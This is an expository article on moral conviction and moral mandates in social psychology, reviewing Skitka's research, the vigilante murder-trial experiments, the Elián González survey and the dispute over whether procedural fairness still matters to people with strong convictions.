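# Moral conviction and the acceptance of illegitimate means

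## What moral conviction is and how it is measured

Two people can oppose the same policy equally strongly but for different reasons. Suppose a state plans to legalize marijuana, and two neighbors, Anna and Ruth, both strongly oppose it. Anna dislikes the smell and expects more of it on her street. Ruth thinks selling the drug is wrong, and would still think so if the nearest shop were a hundred miles away. A pollster who asked only how strongly they oppose the plan would get the same answer from both.

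In social psychology, moral conviction is a person's own sense that an attitude reflects their core beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. People can feel it slightly or strongly. A strong attitude held with moral conviction, so that one particular outcome seems required, is called a moral mandate. Studies find that people with a moral mandate judge fairness more by whether the required outcome came about than by whether the procedure was proper. This is called the moral mandate effect.

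Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has led research on moral conviction since the early 2000s. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews about twenty years of this research. People with stronger moral convictions vote more and take part in more activism. In Hungary, those who saw the refugee crisis in moral terms were more likely to help in shelters and collect donations. People with strong convictions are also more willing to accept lying, cheating and violence to get the outcome they want. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) likewise describes both courage against injustice and willingness to resort to vigilantism among people with strong moral convictions.

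Illegitimate means are ways of pursuing a goal that break the law or widely shared rules, such as lying, cheating, violence, petty theft and damage to property. Procedural fairness is the fairness of the way people reach a decision, not of the result. Examples include holding a hearing, applying neutral rules and following due process. An authority has legitimacy when people believe that it has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it.

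### The domain theory of attitudes

Skitka explains the difference between Anna and Ruth with a domain theory of attitudes, which divides attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives. A preference is a matter of taste, and people easily tolerate tastes that differ from their own. A convention is a rule set by a group or an authority, and it applies only within the group's borders. For example, Americans think it wrong to drive on the left at home but acceptable in Britain. A person who holds a moral imperative believes it applies everywhere. The distinction comes from research on child development, which found that children as young as 39 months can tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention.

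The same position can fall into any of these domains. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, give the example of support for legal marijuana. One person might support it because they enjoy the drug, another because many other states have legalized it, and a third because they see it as a matter of right and wrong.

Skitka and her co-authors expect people to experience a moral attitude as a fact about the world, valid in every culture, and to keep to it whatever the law or the authorities decide. People do this because they believe their duties come from the moral purpose behind a rule rather than from the rule itself, not because they are hostile to authority as such. The researchers also expect the attitude to come with strong emotion, feel like an obligation to act, resist change, and leave people with little tolerance for those who disagree.

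Much of the evidence fits. Supporters and opponents of the 2003 Iraq war reacted more emotionally if their position was a moral conviction, even after researchers controlled for the strength of the attitude. G. Scott Morgan studied a graduate assistants' strike, a faculty union drive and students' reactions to a compulsory graduation test. In all three cases, a sense of obligation statistically explained the link between moral conviction and the intention to take part, while a belief that taking part would make a difference did not. In other experiments, people sat farther away from someone who disagreed with them on an issue they saw as moral, and compromised less in bargaining games about politics. The findings on resistance to change are mixed. Skitka and colleagues report that morally convinced people tend to resist practical arguments but can be swayed by moral arguments for the other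 side.

Moralization is the process by which an attitude becomes a moral conviction, or a stronger one. *Moralizing Consent* (Gantman, Duker and colleagues, 2025) uses smoking to illustrate its two forms. Moral recognition occurs when someone who used to regard smoking as a matter of taste comes to think it wrong. Moral amplification occurs when someone who already thought it somewhat wrong comes to think it extremely wrong.

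### Asking people whether an issue is moral

Researchers usually measure moral conviction by asking people about it directly. Novak and Skitka asked their participants these questions, with X standing for the issue.

| Quantity | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | To what extent is your position on X "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right and wrong"; "a reflection of your core moral beliefs and convictions" | Five steps, from "not at all" to "very much" |
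| Importance | The same opening, then "something that you care a lot about"; "personally important to you" | The same five steps |
| Certainty | The same opening, then "something you are certain about"; "something you are sure you are correct about" | The same five steps |
| Position and extremity | Whether the person supports or opposes X, and how strongly | Combined into a scale from −5 to 5 |

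A person's score is the average of their two conviction answers. Among 320 students at a Midwestern US university, the mean score was 3.39 out of 5 for same-sex marriage, 3.12 for gun control and 2.97 for the death penalty. All three means are near the middle answer, "moderately", but individual scores varied a good deal, with standard deviations of about 1.2 to 1.3.

The number and wording of the questions vary between studies. Some of Skitka's early studies used a single question. In 2003, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues used a nine-point scale on which people rated, among other things, how far their position was "a moral stance". In the more recent *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, participants also rated how far they felt sleep aids were "a moral issue".

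Researchers who decide in advance which issues are moral may misjudge how the people they study see those issues. After the 2004 American presidential election, political scientists compared the weight of "moral" issues (abortion, gay marriage) with that of supposedly nonmoral ones (the Iraq war, the economy) in people's votes. Nobody had asked the voters whether they saw the war as a moral question, and many may have. Stanley Milgram, whose experiments tested whether ordinary people would obey orders to hurt someone, concluded that few can resist authority even when it violates basic morality. He also had not asked his participants whether they saw their situation in moral terms.

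People disagree about which issues are moral. Luttrell and Togans (2020) cite a study in which participants sorted 40 issues, including abortion, same-sex marriage and the use of animals in medical research, into moral and nonmoral ones. No issue was called moral by every participant. In a 2019 survey, 31% of Americans said that abortion is not a moral issue. A researcher who labels abortion "moral" therefore misclassifies nearly a third of the public and doesn't know which people are misclassified.

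People who are asked how far a view connects to their moral beliefs may give the answer they think they ought to give. Gantman and colleagues imagine a feminist activist asking a friend this about his feelings on sexual consent. To avoid asking directly, they prefer to look for the "signature" of a moralized idea, which is whether people treat it as objectively true, valid for everyone, widely shared and a call to action. But Skitka and her co-authors want to test whether moral convictions feel objective and universal, and researchers cannot test this if they have already used those features to identify the convictions. Skitka's review therefore excludes studies that use such measures. Decety and his co-authors, by contrast, include absoluteness, objectivity and universality in their definition of strong moral conviction.

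A moral conviction concerns an attitude rather than a belief about facts. The belief that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity (an extinction belief) is about facts, so a person may hold it with or without a moral conviction about what should be done. A person who has a moral conviction may still care about consequences. To find out, a researcher has to ask whether the person would oppose something even if it proved safe and beneficial. Answering yes is known as consequence insensitivity. Researchers have also put this question to people who object to AI.

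### How closely conviction goes with a sense of objective truth

In work presented at a conference in 2020, Morgan and Skitka tested whether moral conviction is linked to seeing one's position as objectively true and universally applicable. They asked people how far each of the three described their position on issues such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Skitka and colleagues report that a meta-analysis pooling results for 21 issues from three studies found that moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with perceived objectivity and 0.44 with perceived universality.

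A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If conviction about an issue were unrelated to perceived objectivity, about 50 of every 100 people with above-median conviction would also be above the median on objectivity. With a correlation of 0.50, about 67 would be, and with 0.44, about 65, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Psychologists count this as a large effect. But about a third of the more convinced people still see their position as less of a plain fact than the typical respondent does, so the "signature" is only a rough substitute for asking people directly.

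A 2012 experiment by Jay Van Bavel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants judged whether an action was morally right or wrong, practically good or bad, or pleasant or unpleasant. Those who made the moral judgment were then quicker to say whether everybody should act that way.

### Keeping conviction apart from attitude strength

Attitude strength is how extreme, important and certain an attitude is, whether or not its holder sees it as moral. Ruth's and Anna's attitudes are equally strong, but most people's attitudes differ in strength. People who see an issue as moral also tend to care about it more and to be surer of their view. If they are more forgiving of a lie told for their side, the reason may be moral conviction, or simply that they care more about winning.

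To separate moral conviction from attitude strength, researchers enter extremity, importance and certainty into the same regression as conviction. They can then estimate how far the outcome differs between people whose attitudes are equally strong but differ in moral conviction. Luttrell and Togans asked 607 students about their attitude to alcohol and how far it rested on morality, then asked 454 of them for their attitude again about two months later. Attitudes were more stable among students with a high moral score. A one-point difference in the first answer predicted a difference of 0.83 points in the second for these students, compared with 0.67 points for students with a low moral score. When Luttrell and Togans controlled for certainty, importance, ambivalence, knowledge and ease of answering, the gap in stability shrank and was no longer statistically significant (p = .09). In their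 other four studies, on different topics, it remained significant after similar controls, though it was small and varied by topic.

Researchers disagree about whether moral conviction is a different kind of thing from attitude strength. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, define strong attitudes as those that last and influence thought and action, and count a moral basis as one source of strength, alongside certainty and importance. Skitka objects that the usual measures of strength sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction, which would be odd if they all measured the same thing. The two views differ less in practice, because Petty and colleagues also hold that the sources of strength are best kept distinct, so on either view researchers have to measure moral conviction separately.

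Statistical control can make the estimated effect of conviction too large or too small. Two questions on importance do not fully measure how much a person cares, and the unmeasured part may be mistaken for an effect of conviction. But if Ruth is so certain because she sees the issue as moral, comparing her only with equally certain people removes part of the effect of her conviction.

### Conviction and personal identity

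According to one explanation, fair treatment, such as a hearing and a respectful official, assures people of their standing in the group, so they accept even a decision that goes against them. If moral convictions have more to do with being true to oneself than with belonging, that assurance should count for less when a conviction is at stake, and people should care less about procedure. Researchers had long inferred this without measuring it, until Novak and Skitka set out to test it directly.

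They asked participants how far their attitude on an issue reflected personal identity ("My true self", "My internal guiding principles") and social identity ("A signal to others that I am a good group member", "Reputation"). The first study included the 320 students already mentioned, and the second included another 364. In the third, 150 Americans and 150 Indians answered online about taxes on fossil fuels, oil exploration and a ban on plastic bags, straws and cutlery. The personal score predicted moral conviction on all six issues. The social score also correlated with conviction on its own, but it added almost nothing once the personal score was in the same regression (standardized coefficients were .47 to .79 for personal identity and at most .07 for social identity). Indian participants reported more of both kinds of identity than Americans, but the pattern was nearly the same in both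 countries.

The result is consistent with the explanation but falls well short of proving it. Nobody in these studies judged a procedure or a decision. Personal identity uniquely accounted for only 1% to 8% of the differences in conviction, and importance and certainty predicted conviction as well or better. The two researchers also note that people may have absorbed their group's views so early in life that these now feel like their own. Nor do they know whether an attitude becomes moral because it feels central to the self or the other way round.

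### From calling a result fair to breaking the law

"Accepting illegitimate means" can refer to very different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another. Ruth's case, after the state has legalized marijuana by a proper vote, gives a rough scale from the mildest outcome to the gravest:

1. **Calling a result fair.** Ruth calls the outcome unfair because the wrong side won, however well the officials ran the vote.
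2. **Rejecting an authority.** She denies that the state had the right to decide, or that she has to obey the new law.
3. **Excusing someone else's wrongdoing.** A campaigner on her side has made up a statistic, and she finds that acceptable.
4. **Intending to do wrong.** She tells an interviewer that she would smash the window of a marijuana shop.
5. **Doing it.** She smashes one.

Many people who go as far as one of these never go on to the next. Ruth risks nothing by having an opinion about a vote, but she may get a criminal record for breaking a window. Psychologists have long known that attitudes can be poor predictors of action even in harmless matters. Petty and his co-authors mention people who favor protecting the environment but do not recycle their cardboard. Research on moral conviction has also found a gap between intention and action. Hornsey and two colleagues reported in 2007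 that people with moral conviction said they intended to go against their group's norm but did not do so.

Stronger attitudes do not always lead to more extreme acts either. Petty and colleagues describe findings in which people whose certainty was threatened acted more extremely to restore it, so a weaker attitude led to more extreme behavior. Most research on moral conviction and illegitimate means concerns the first three outcomes on the scale. In their discussion of this research, Skitka and colleagues describe only one kind of wrongdoing that participants committed in a laboratory, a petty theft.

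### Why most of the findings do not show cause

Psychologists can rarely assign moral conviction at random, as doctors assign a drug in a trial, so they measure the convictions participants already have. If participants with stronger convictions excuse more lying, conviction may be the cause. But people who are angry by temperament, or loyal to a party, may both moralize politics and excuse lying. People may also excuse what their side has done first and then find moral grounds for it. Controls help only against the rival causes that researchers have thought of and measured.

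Many studies manipulate another factor but only measure moral conviction. In a study of a donation to a charity with a position on abortion, the experimenters decided which participants had a say in dividing the money, but not which ones regarded abortion as a moral question. The study can therefore show how having a say affects people's judgments, but a difference between strongly and weakly convinced participants may be due to other ways in which they differ.

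Following the same people over time helps show whether moral conviction comes before or after the emotions and expectations associated with it. During the 2012 American presidential campaign, Mark Brandt and colleagues found that moral conviction about the candidates predicted people's later enthusiasm and hostility toward them, and how much harm or good people later expected from their election. Emotion also predicted later changes in conviction, so each may influence the other.

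A few researchers have changed people's moral conviction experimentally. In an experiment by Daniel Wisneski and Skitka, participants who consciously saw pictures of aborted fetuses came to hold their views on abortion with more moral conviction than those who saw office furniture. But the pictures also disgusted them, and any later difference in behavior could be due to the disgust. Gantman and colleagues used a gentler method outside the laboratory. In 2017, they randomly assigned students entering parties at two campus clubs to read either a factual definition of sexual consent or a moral statement about it. The moral statement made students think about consent in more moral terms at the club that already had a consent pledge, but at the club without one, the factual definition had that effect. Moral language therefore does not reliably raise moral conviction.

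In a 2016 experiment that Luttrell and Togans cite, Luttrell and other colleagues led participants to believe that an attitude they already had was based on moral concerns. These participants then resisted persuasion more, without necessarily becoming more certain of the attitude or finding it more important. This is good evidence that seeing an attitude as moral can itself make people hold on to it, but the experiment did not test whether they would also excuse a lie or break a rule.

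## A vigilante killing and a fair trial

In 1992, a jury with no Black members acquitted the Los Angeles police officers on trial for beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, and people rioted. The rioters may have been angry that the jury was unrepresentative, or that officers they believed guilty had gone free, or both. We can't tell which from the riots alone, because the procedure and the verdict were part of the same trial. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, invented a murder trial so that they could vary the procedure and the verdict separately.

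Earlier researchers had found that people generally accept an unfavorable result if a fair procedure produced it, which they called the "fair process effect." The effect also depended on what else people knew. For example, an employee who knows what her colleagues earn can judge her raise directly, but one who doesn't has to rely on how her boss decided it. Skitka and Houston expected a moral mandate to work like knowledge of the colleagues' pay. People who thought justice required a particular verdict would judge fairness by whether the court reached it, and only people without such a view would rely on the procedure.

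Skitka and Houston first asked 61 students at a large urban university what justice requires of a trial. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave average ratings above 7 to statements that a just trial convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent. They were neutral (5.08) about letting some guilty people go free because nobody could prove their guilt "beyond a shadow of a doubt". Courts require only proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the wording may have lowered that rating. Few people would probably disagree that a just trial convicts the guilty, and the statements didn't measure whether the students' views came from their beliefs about right and wrong. Skitka and Houston nevertheless took the answers to show that laypeople have moral mandates about verdicts. In the experiments that followed, they assumed that readers who knew whether the defendant was guilty would have such a mandate.

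### A detective who lies to a magistrate

In the first experiment, 136 students each read one of twelve versions of a newspaper story. In the story, a burglar murders a young married couple. An informer's tip leads a detective to Smith, a paroled burglar who is a cousin of one of the victims. The detective gets a warrant, searches Smith's apartment and finds items that may be connected to the crime, and Smith goes on trial.

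In some versions, readers learned that Smith had bragged to friends about the murders. In others, a friend of Smith's had bragged about committing them himself. The police did not know about either boast. In the remaining versions, people familiar with the investigation disagreed deeply about whether Smith was guilty.

The detective's conduct also varied. In one version, he truthfully told the magistrate that he had never dealt with the informer before. The magistrate granted the warrant anyway, but the trial judge later ruled that the magistrate had been wrong to grant it and excluded the evidence. In the other version, the detective lied that the informer had a long record of reliability, and the judge, unaware of the lie, admitted the evidence. The jury then either convicted or acquitted Smith.

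The students rated the fairness of the outcome from −4 to +4. Whether the verdict matched Smith's guilt or innocence accounted for 41% of the variation in their ratings. When they knew he was guilty or knew he was innocent, the detective's honesty made no significant difference. When his guilt was unclear, their average rating was 1.04 if the detective was honest and −0.41 if he lied, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06).

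The lie mattered more when the researchers asked about the procedure. Students rated the investigation and trial at 0.29 when the detective was honest and −1.29 when the detective lied. The detective's conduct accounted for 17% of the variation in these ratings, and whether the verdict matched Smith's actual guilt or innocence accounted for 14%. So the students disapproved of the misconduct, but this did not affect their judgment of the outcome when they knew whether Smith was guilty.

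Skitka and Houston had also predicted that people who saw a wrong verdict would revise their opinion of the procedure, and the ratings fit this. Students who knew Smith was innocent rated the procedure 1.66 after an acquittal and −2.21 after a conviction. But convicting an innocent man is a failure of the legal process as well as a bad result, so rating the process lower for it need not be a bias. Some of the published averages also cannot be right. When Smith's guilt was unclear, students rated the procedure −0.21 on average after either verdict, yet the published average for the whole group is 0.79.

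### A killing outside the courthouse

The students may have ignored the procedure because lying to a magistrate is a milder wrong than convicting an innocent man. Skitka and Houston therefore ran a second experiment, with 123 students and a much more serious breach of procedure. This time the detective was honest in every version, and Smith always died. In half of the versions, a jury convicted him and the state executed him. In the other half, the father of the murdered husband shot Smith dead as officers led him into the courthouse on the first day of the trial. The father collapsed, sobbing about avenging his son and daughter-in-law, and the police took him into custody. As before, readers learned that Smith was guilty, that he was innocent, or that his guilt was in doubt.

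The students rated three statements about the outcome, including "Smith deserved what happened to him". The table shows how much the procedure changed their judgments in both experiments.

| What readers learned about Smith | Honest or lying detective | Execution after a trial or killing by a vigilante |
|---|---|---|
| He was guilty | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| He was innocent | No significant difference | No significant difference |
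| His guilt was unclear | 1.04 if honest, −0.41 if lying (p = .06) | 0.35 after a trial, −1.29 after a vigilante killing (p < .05) |

Skitka and Houston conclude that students saw a guilty man's death as equally fair whether he was executed or killed by a vigilante, but their figures support only a weaker claim. Each version had only about 20 students, and with groups that small, a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) reaches significance only about one time in three. The test statistics imply that the ratings for the guilty Smith differed between the two deaths by about one point on the nine-point scale, if the groups were equal in size. That is three-fifths of the gap for the Smith whose guilt was unclear. The statistics do not show which death was rated fairer, and the difference may be due to chance, but it is too large to count as evidence that the two ratings were equal.

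The central claim is that the effect of procedure depended on Smith's apparent guilt. Skitka and Houston report no test of this claim on the ratings of the outcome in the first experiment. For the second, they report a significant result, with a value of 5.64. Given the three separate comparisons, that value could be about 4.0 at most, so at least one of the published numbers is probably a misprint.

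The students' ratings of the procedure did not entirely match the predictions either. Skitka and Houston had expected students who knew Smith was guilty to rate the shooting as fair a procedure as the trial. Instead, students rated the shooting lower, at −0.23 compared with 0.30 for the trial, and the gap did not depend significantly on whether Smith was guilty. The gap was still small, given how different a shooting is from a jury trial. Even when judging the procedure, students gave more weight to Smith's guilt or innocence, which accounted for 23% of the variation in these ratings, than to whether there was a trial or a shooting, which accounted for only 9%.

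### Knowing the truth and having a moral conviction

Readers who knew that Smith was guilty may have felt that justice demanded his punishment. But they also didn't need a trial to find out what he had done, and that alone could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose an airline charges two travelers for overweight suitcases, and only one of them weighed hers at home. She knows whether the fee is right even if the airport scale is faulty. The other traveler has only the scale to go on, so she will care more about whether it works, even if neither has a moral conviction about the fee.

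The second experiment contains a hint that knowledge mattered more than any moral demand. Skitka and Houston asked the students whether "true justice" required Smith's punishment and whether it required his release. Students who knew he was guilty agreed strongly that it required punishment (3.19 on a scale from −4 to +4), while those who knew he was innocent agreed only mildly that it required his release (1.19). Students who were unsure also leaned toward punishment (1.56). Taken at face value, these ratings mean that the unsure students felt at least as strong a demand for a particular outcome as those who knew Smith was innocent. Yet the procedure changed only the unsure students' judgments. Moral mandates don't easily explain this pattern, which makes more sense if people use a trial to learn what they do not already know.

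To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people who are equally sure of the facts but differ in moral conviction. Skitka and Houston did not ask about moral conviction the way that later became standard. They acknowledge that researchers still had to show that moral mandates explain more than strong attitudes do. As early support, they mention unpublished work on the 2000 American presidential election. People who tied their choice of candidate to their core moral values reacted differently to proposals for resolving the disputed result, even after controls for strength of preference and party loyalty.

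### A say in dividing a donation

Christopher Bauman and Skitka published an experiment in 2009 that avoids part of this problem because it concerned people's own views on abortion. Each participant belonged to a group that made a decision about dividing a donation to a charity, and the researchers either gave the participant a say or denied them one. The charity's aims either matched the participant's position on abortion or conflicted with it.

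Participants thought having a say was fairer than not having one. But among those with a strong moral conviction about abortion, having a say did not affect how fair the choice of charity seemed. According to Skitka and colleagues, their judgment depended only on whether the charity shared their position.

The comparison with the airport scale is weaker here because no hearing could have uncovered a hidden fact about the charity, as a trial could about Smith. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the murder stories that conviction itself plays a part, though it does not rule out attitude strength as the cause. Skitka's review does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Denying someone a say in a donation is also a slight wrong compared with lying to a magistrate or shooting a prisoner, and people who accept it might well object to something worse.

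*When do fair procedures not matter?* (Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies, with 108 and 277 participants. When an outcome violated a central part of people's identity, having a say did not improve their ratings of the outcome or the procedure. They tended to doubt that anyone had considered their opinions before making the decision. Skitka and Houston had predicted this kind of fault-finding but had not observed it directly. However, the 2009 studies tested threats to identity, which are only partly related to moral conviction. In the charity experiment, people still recognized that having a say was fairer.

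### What the students were not asked

Someone who reads that a murderer has died in a prison fight may think he deserved to die and still want the state to prosecute the prisoner who killed him. A person can judge a death to be deserved without approving of the killer, and can approve of the killer without being willing to kill.

The ratings of the outcome in the second experiment concern only the first of these judgments. Two of the three statements were about what Smith deserved. Students were not asked whether the father had done wrong, whether a court should punish him, or whether they would have done the same in his place. Students who thought that Smith deserved to die may still have wanted the father in prison. The story also made the father easy to pity, since he was a grieving parent who broke down at once and hurt nobody else. Even if students had approved of him, they might not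 have approved of a stranger who shot Smith to make a political point.

In their discussion, Skitka and Houston write that a moral mandate seems to make any procedure acceptable if it brings about the required result, and they ask how far it is from accepting vigilantism by others to justifying one's own. Their data are not enough to answer that question, and the claim about "any procedure" conflicts with the lower ratings that students gave to the lying detective and the shooting. In a later review, Skitka nonetheless cites the experiment, along with other studies, to support the conclusion that people tolerate "nearly any means" to a morally preferred end. Evidence that this is true of violence would have to come from other work, such as research on attitudes to violence at protests.

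Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016) put the claim more cautiously in *Morality and Justice*, and their wording fits these experiments better. They argue that when people have a moral stake in a decision, their sense of fairness depends more on whether the authorities get it "right" than on whether the authorities give people a say or treat them with dignity. On this account, procedure may still matter to some degree.

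Both experiments in the 2001 paper used invented crimes, although the second presented its story as real, and Skitka and Houston say the students believed it. No participant had known the victims, lived near the courthouse, or faced consequences for an opinion about Smith. People might care more about due process if they could imagine being the next suspect, or less if the victims were their own relatives. The participants were university students who took part for course credit more than two decades ago. Students may know less about trials than older people who have served on juries. The first experiment divided its 136 participants among twelve versions, about eleven per version.

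No published study appears to have directly replicated either murder-trial experiment, so the vigilante result rests on a single group of 123 students. Researchers instead turned to issues on which people already had moral convictions. Skitka (2002) studied moral mandates on abortion, civil rights and immigration, where she did not have to infer them from a defendant's apparent guilt. Surveys about actual government decisions followed, as did a dispute over whether procedure still matters to people with a moral mandate. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defend the effect but grant that how fair such people consider a procedure beforehand sometimes predicts how fair they consider it once they know the outcome.

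## The seizure of Elián González and the dispute over fair procedure

In November 1999, fishermen found a five-year-old Cuban boy, Elián González, floating on an inner tube off the coast of Florida. His mother had drowned after their boat sank. Immigration officials placed him with his great-uncle's family in Miami. The family wanted him to grow up in the United States, but his father in Cuba asked for him back. In January 2000, officials decided that the father had the right to speak for the boy. The relatives went to court and refused to hand him over. Before dawn on April 22, armed federal agents broke into the house and took Elián to his father. On June 28, after the relatives had lost in court, father and son flew home to Cuba.

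Many Americans had firm opinions about where Elián belonged long before anyone knew how the case would end. Skitka and the psychologist Elizabeth Mullen therefore used the case as a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers bring about the change under study. They could ask people before the raid what they thought of the procedures, then test whether those opinions or people's moral mandates better predicted their reactions to it. The study, published in 2002, used a national random sample of Americans (Mullen and Nadler, 2008, *Moral spillovers*). These people were judging something their own government had done, whereas the students in the vigilante experiment had read about an invented crime.

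### The value protection model

Skitka and Mullen were testing what Skitka calls the value protection model, an explanation of the moral mandate effect that begins with personal identity. Skitka describes moral mandates as selective expressions of the values most central to a person's sense of who they are. They are selective because people do not feel bound to defend every outcome that touches on something they value. Two people may both prize family and political freedom, but if one feels that Elián must go back to his father and the other sees good reasons for both results and would accept either, only the first has a moral mandate about the case.

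The model then describes what happens when an authority has to decide the matter:

1. As long as nothing threatens the required outcome, the mandate does not affect how people see the authority. In her study of abortion, civil rights and immigration, Skitka found that having a mandate was unrelated to how fair people thought the procedures of political institutions were, provided those institutions posed no obvious threat to it.
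2. A decision, or the prospect of one, puts the outcome at risk. People are now motivated to protect it, because losing would mean giving up something that defines them.
3. They sort what others do into the legitimate and the unforgivable, according to whether it serves the required outcome. Skitka and Houston expected people to apply this test to authorities, to their own group and even to themselves.
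4. If the authority delivers the required outcome, people judge both the result and the procedure to be fair. If it does not, they judge both to be unfair, whatever they thought of the procedure before.

In a later account, Skitka and colleagues add that people who are certain which decision is right treat a wrong one as a sign that the system is broken, so their earlier trust in the authority should matter little.

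The same account lists conditions that make people more likely to judge fairness in moral terms. Besides moral conviction about the outcome, they include a threat to people's idea of morality, feelings such as outrage or guilt, doubts about their own moral authenticity, and reminders of death. People's material and social needs also have to be at least minimally met. A list this long makes the theory harder to refute. If someone with a strong conviction still cares about procedure, a defender can reply that the person was worried about money or status at the time.

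The Elián survey allowed a fairly direct test of the value protection model against the older research on fair procedure. If the older research is right, people who thought well of the procedures before the raid should have been more willing to accept the result, even if they had wanted a different one. According to the model, their opinion of the procedures beforehand should have made little difference if they had a moral mandate.

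### Opinions before and after the raid

Skitka and Mullen collected opinions before the raid, after it, and again after Elián had returned to Cuba. They measured how strongly people held a moral mandate about the outcome and how fair people considered the procedures. Once the government had acted, they also measured how fair people considered the outcome and whether people accepted the decision.

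The results fit the model. After the raid and after the boy's return, people's reactions depended mainly on their moral mandates. People who believed he had to go back to his father tended to find both the decision and the way the government reached it fair, while people who believed he had to stay tended to find both unfair. *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (Skitka and Mullen, 2008) reports that among people with strong moral convictions, earlier opinions about procedure had "surprisingly little or no effect" on how fair the outcome seemed or whether they accepted it.

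On April 7–9, Gallup (2000) asked 1,006 adults what the government should do if the relatives refused an order to give Elián up. Fifty-nine percent said the authorities should physically remove him, and 29% said they should not. On the afternoon of the raid, Gallup interviewed another 613 adults. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats approved of the raid, and Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to call the force excessive. Party loyalty is therefore unlikely to explain people's first reactions to this dispute, though it could explain many other disputes over fairness in American politics.

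The polls also suggest a weakness in the sampling. Most Americans got the result they wanted, so a random national sample would have contained fairly few people whose moral mandate the raid violated, and even fewer from the community that felt the violation most. *Custody Case's Losers See a Reviled Cuban Phoenix Rise From the Ashes* (2000), a report in The New York Times, described teenagers driving through Miami's Little Havana with Cuban flags on their antennas and a large American flag flying upside down "in scorn".

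Unlike a laboratory experiment, the survey also could not compare reactions to different outcomes. Every participant lived through the same one, so Skitka and Mullen could not observe how the same people would have reacted if a court had let Elián stay. They could only compare people who wanted different things, and those who wanted him to stay may have differed in other ways, such as in how much they distrusted the federal government or hated Fidel Castro's government. Asking about procedures before the raid removes part of this problem, since it shows who already thought badly of them. Attitude strength may also account for some of the apparent effect.

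### The case for procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler has done much of the leading research on procedural fairness. In *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, Napier and Tyler (2008) reexamined the findings of two papers that Skitka had published in 2002, the Elián survey and the study of abortion, civil rights and immigration. They argued that procedural fairness still matters to people with moral convictions.

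The dispute matters because governments often have to decide questions on which citizens hold opposite moral convictions, and some of them will lose whatever the decision. If a fair hearing helps the losers accept the decision, officials can use one to settle such questions peacefully. Otherwise, a peaceful outcome depends on the losers' convictions being weak.

Tyler had been in a similar dispute before. The political scientist James Gibson had analyzed a survey about whether the Supreme Court could get people to accept an unpopular group's right to demonstrate, and concluded that views of the Court's procedures made no difference. In *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* (1991), Tyler and Rasinski reanalyzed Gibson's data with a model that also allowed for indirect effects, since views of procedure could influence acceptance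 through another belief, such as belief in the Court's legitimacy. With indirect effects included, the data no longer supported Gibson's conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to the Elián survey. If people who trusted the procedures in early April also tended to think the raid had been properly carried out, and thinking so made the result seem fairer, then the April opinion matters, but only through its link to the later one. The size of an indirect effect is the product of its two links. For example, with invented figures, if a difference of one standard deviation in the earlier opinion goes with a difference of 0.3 in the later one, and a difference of one standard deviation in the later opinion changes the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. That is small but may still matter when a whole country is judging a decision. A survey needs about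 350 people to detect a correlation of 0.15 four times out of five, and here all of them would need strong moral convictions. Finding "little or no effect" in a smaller group is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Rating a procedure before or after the result

Much of the disagreement stems from when people rate the procedure. Skitka and Mullen rely on ratings made before the decision. Ratings made afterward make procedure appear more important, because people who call a decision fair usually also say that the authorities reached it fairly.

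Suppose that in early April, Maria and Tom both rated the government's handling of the case 5 out of 7. Maria believes that Elián must stay in the United States, and Tom believes that he must go home. After the raid, Maria rates both the handling and the result 2, while Tom rates both 6. Since they rated the handling equally in April, their ratings of it may differ now only because Tom got the result he wanted and Maria did not. A researcher with only the later ratings would find that opinions of the procedure match opinions of the result perfectly, and might conclude that procedure matters a great deal.

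This is a good reason to prefer the earlier ratings. But in the Elián case those ratings have a serious defect, which makes the objection stronger than it would be in most studies. The raid was itself a procedure, and when Maria gave her rating in April she could not take into account the tear gas, the broken door or the photograph of an agent with a submachine gun confronting the terrified boy. If she thought then that officials were behaving properly and changed her mind when she saw the photograph, she was responding to how the government acted as well as to what it decided. An analysis that uses only her April rating would count her as someone to whom procedure did not matter.

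Tom saw the same photograph and was not put off. He may have overlooked the guns because he got the result he wanted, as the value protection model predicts. Or he may have thought the relatives had left the government no choice, which is an argument about procedure. Two weeks earlier, three-fifths of Gallup's respondents had said they would support removing Elián by force if the family defied an order.

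The earlier ratings were not independent of the outcome either. Officials had said in January that the boy belonged with his father, so people who wanted him to stay already had reason to think badly of the procedures before the raid. To separate the effect of the procedure from that of the outcome, a researcher would need people to learn how the government meant to act without learning what it would decide, but the Miami raid revealed both at once.

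### The reply and its concession

Skitka and Mullen answered Napier and Tyler in the same issue of the journal. They argued that their own way of analyzing the data was better, and maintained that moral convictions override procedural fairness when people judge an outcome or decide whether to accept it. They conceded that people's earlier ratings of a procedure sometimes predict their later ones, even when they have a moral stake in the outcome.

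The concession supplies the first link in the indirect chain. Someone who trusted the procedures in April might still trust them somewhat more in May than someone who never did, even if both hated the result. So moral conviction does not erase people's view of how an authority behaved. The second link remains in dispute because the later rating of the procedure may influence the rating of the outcome, or the outcome may influence both ratings.

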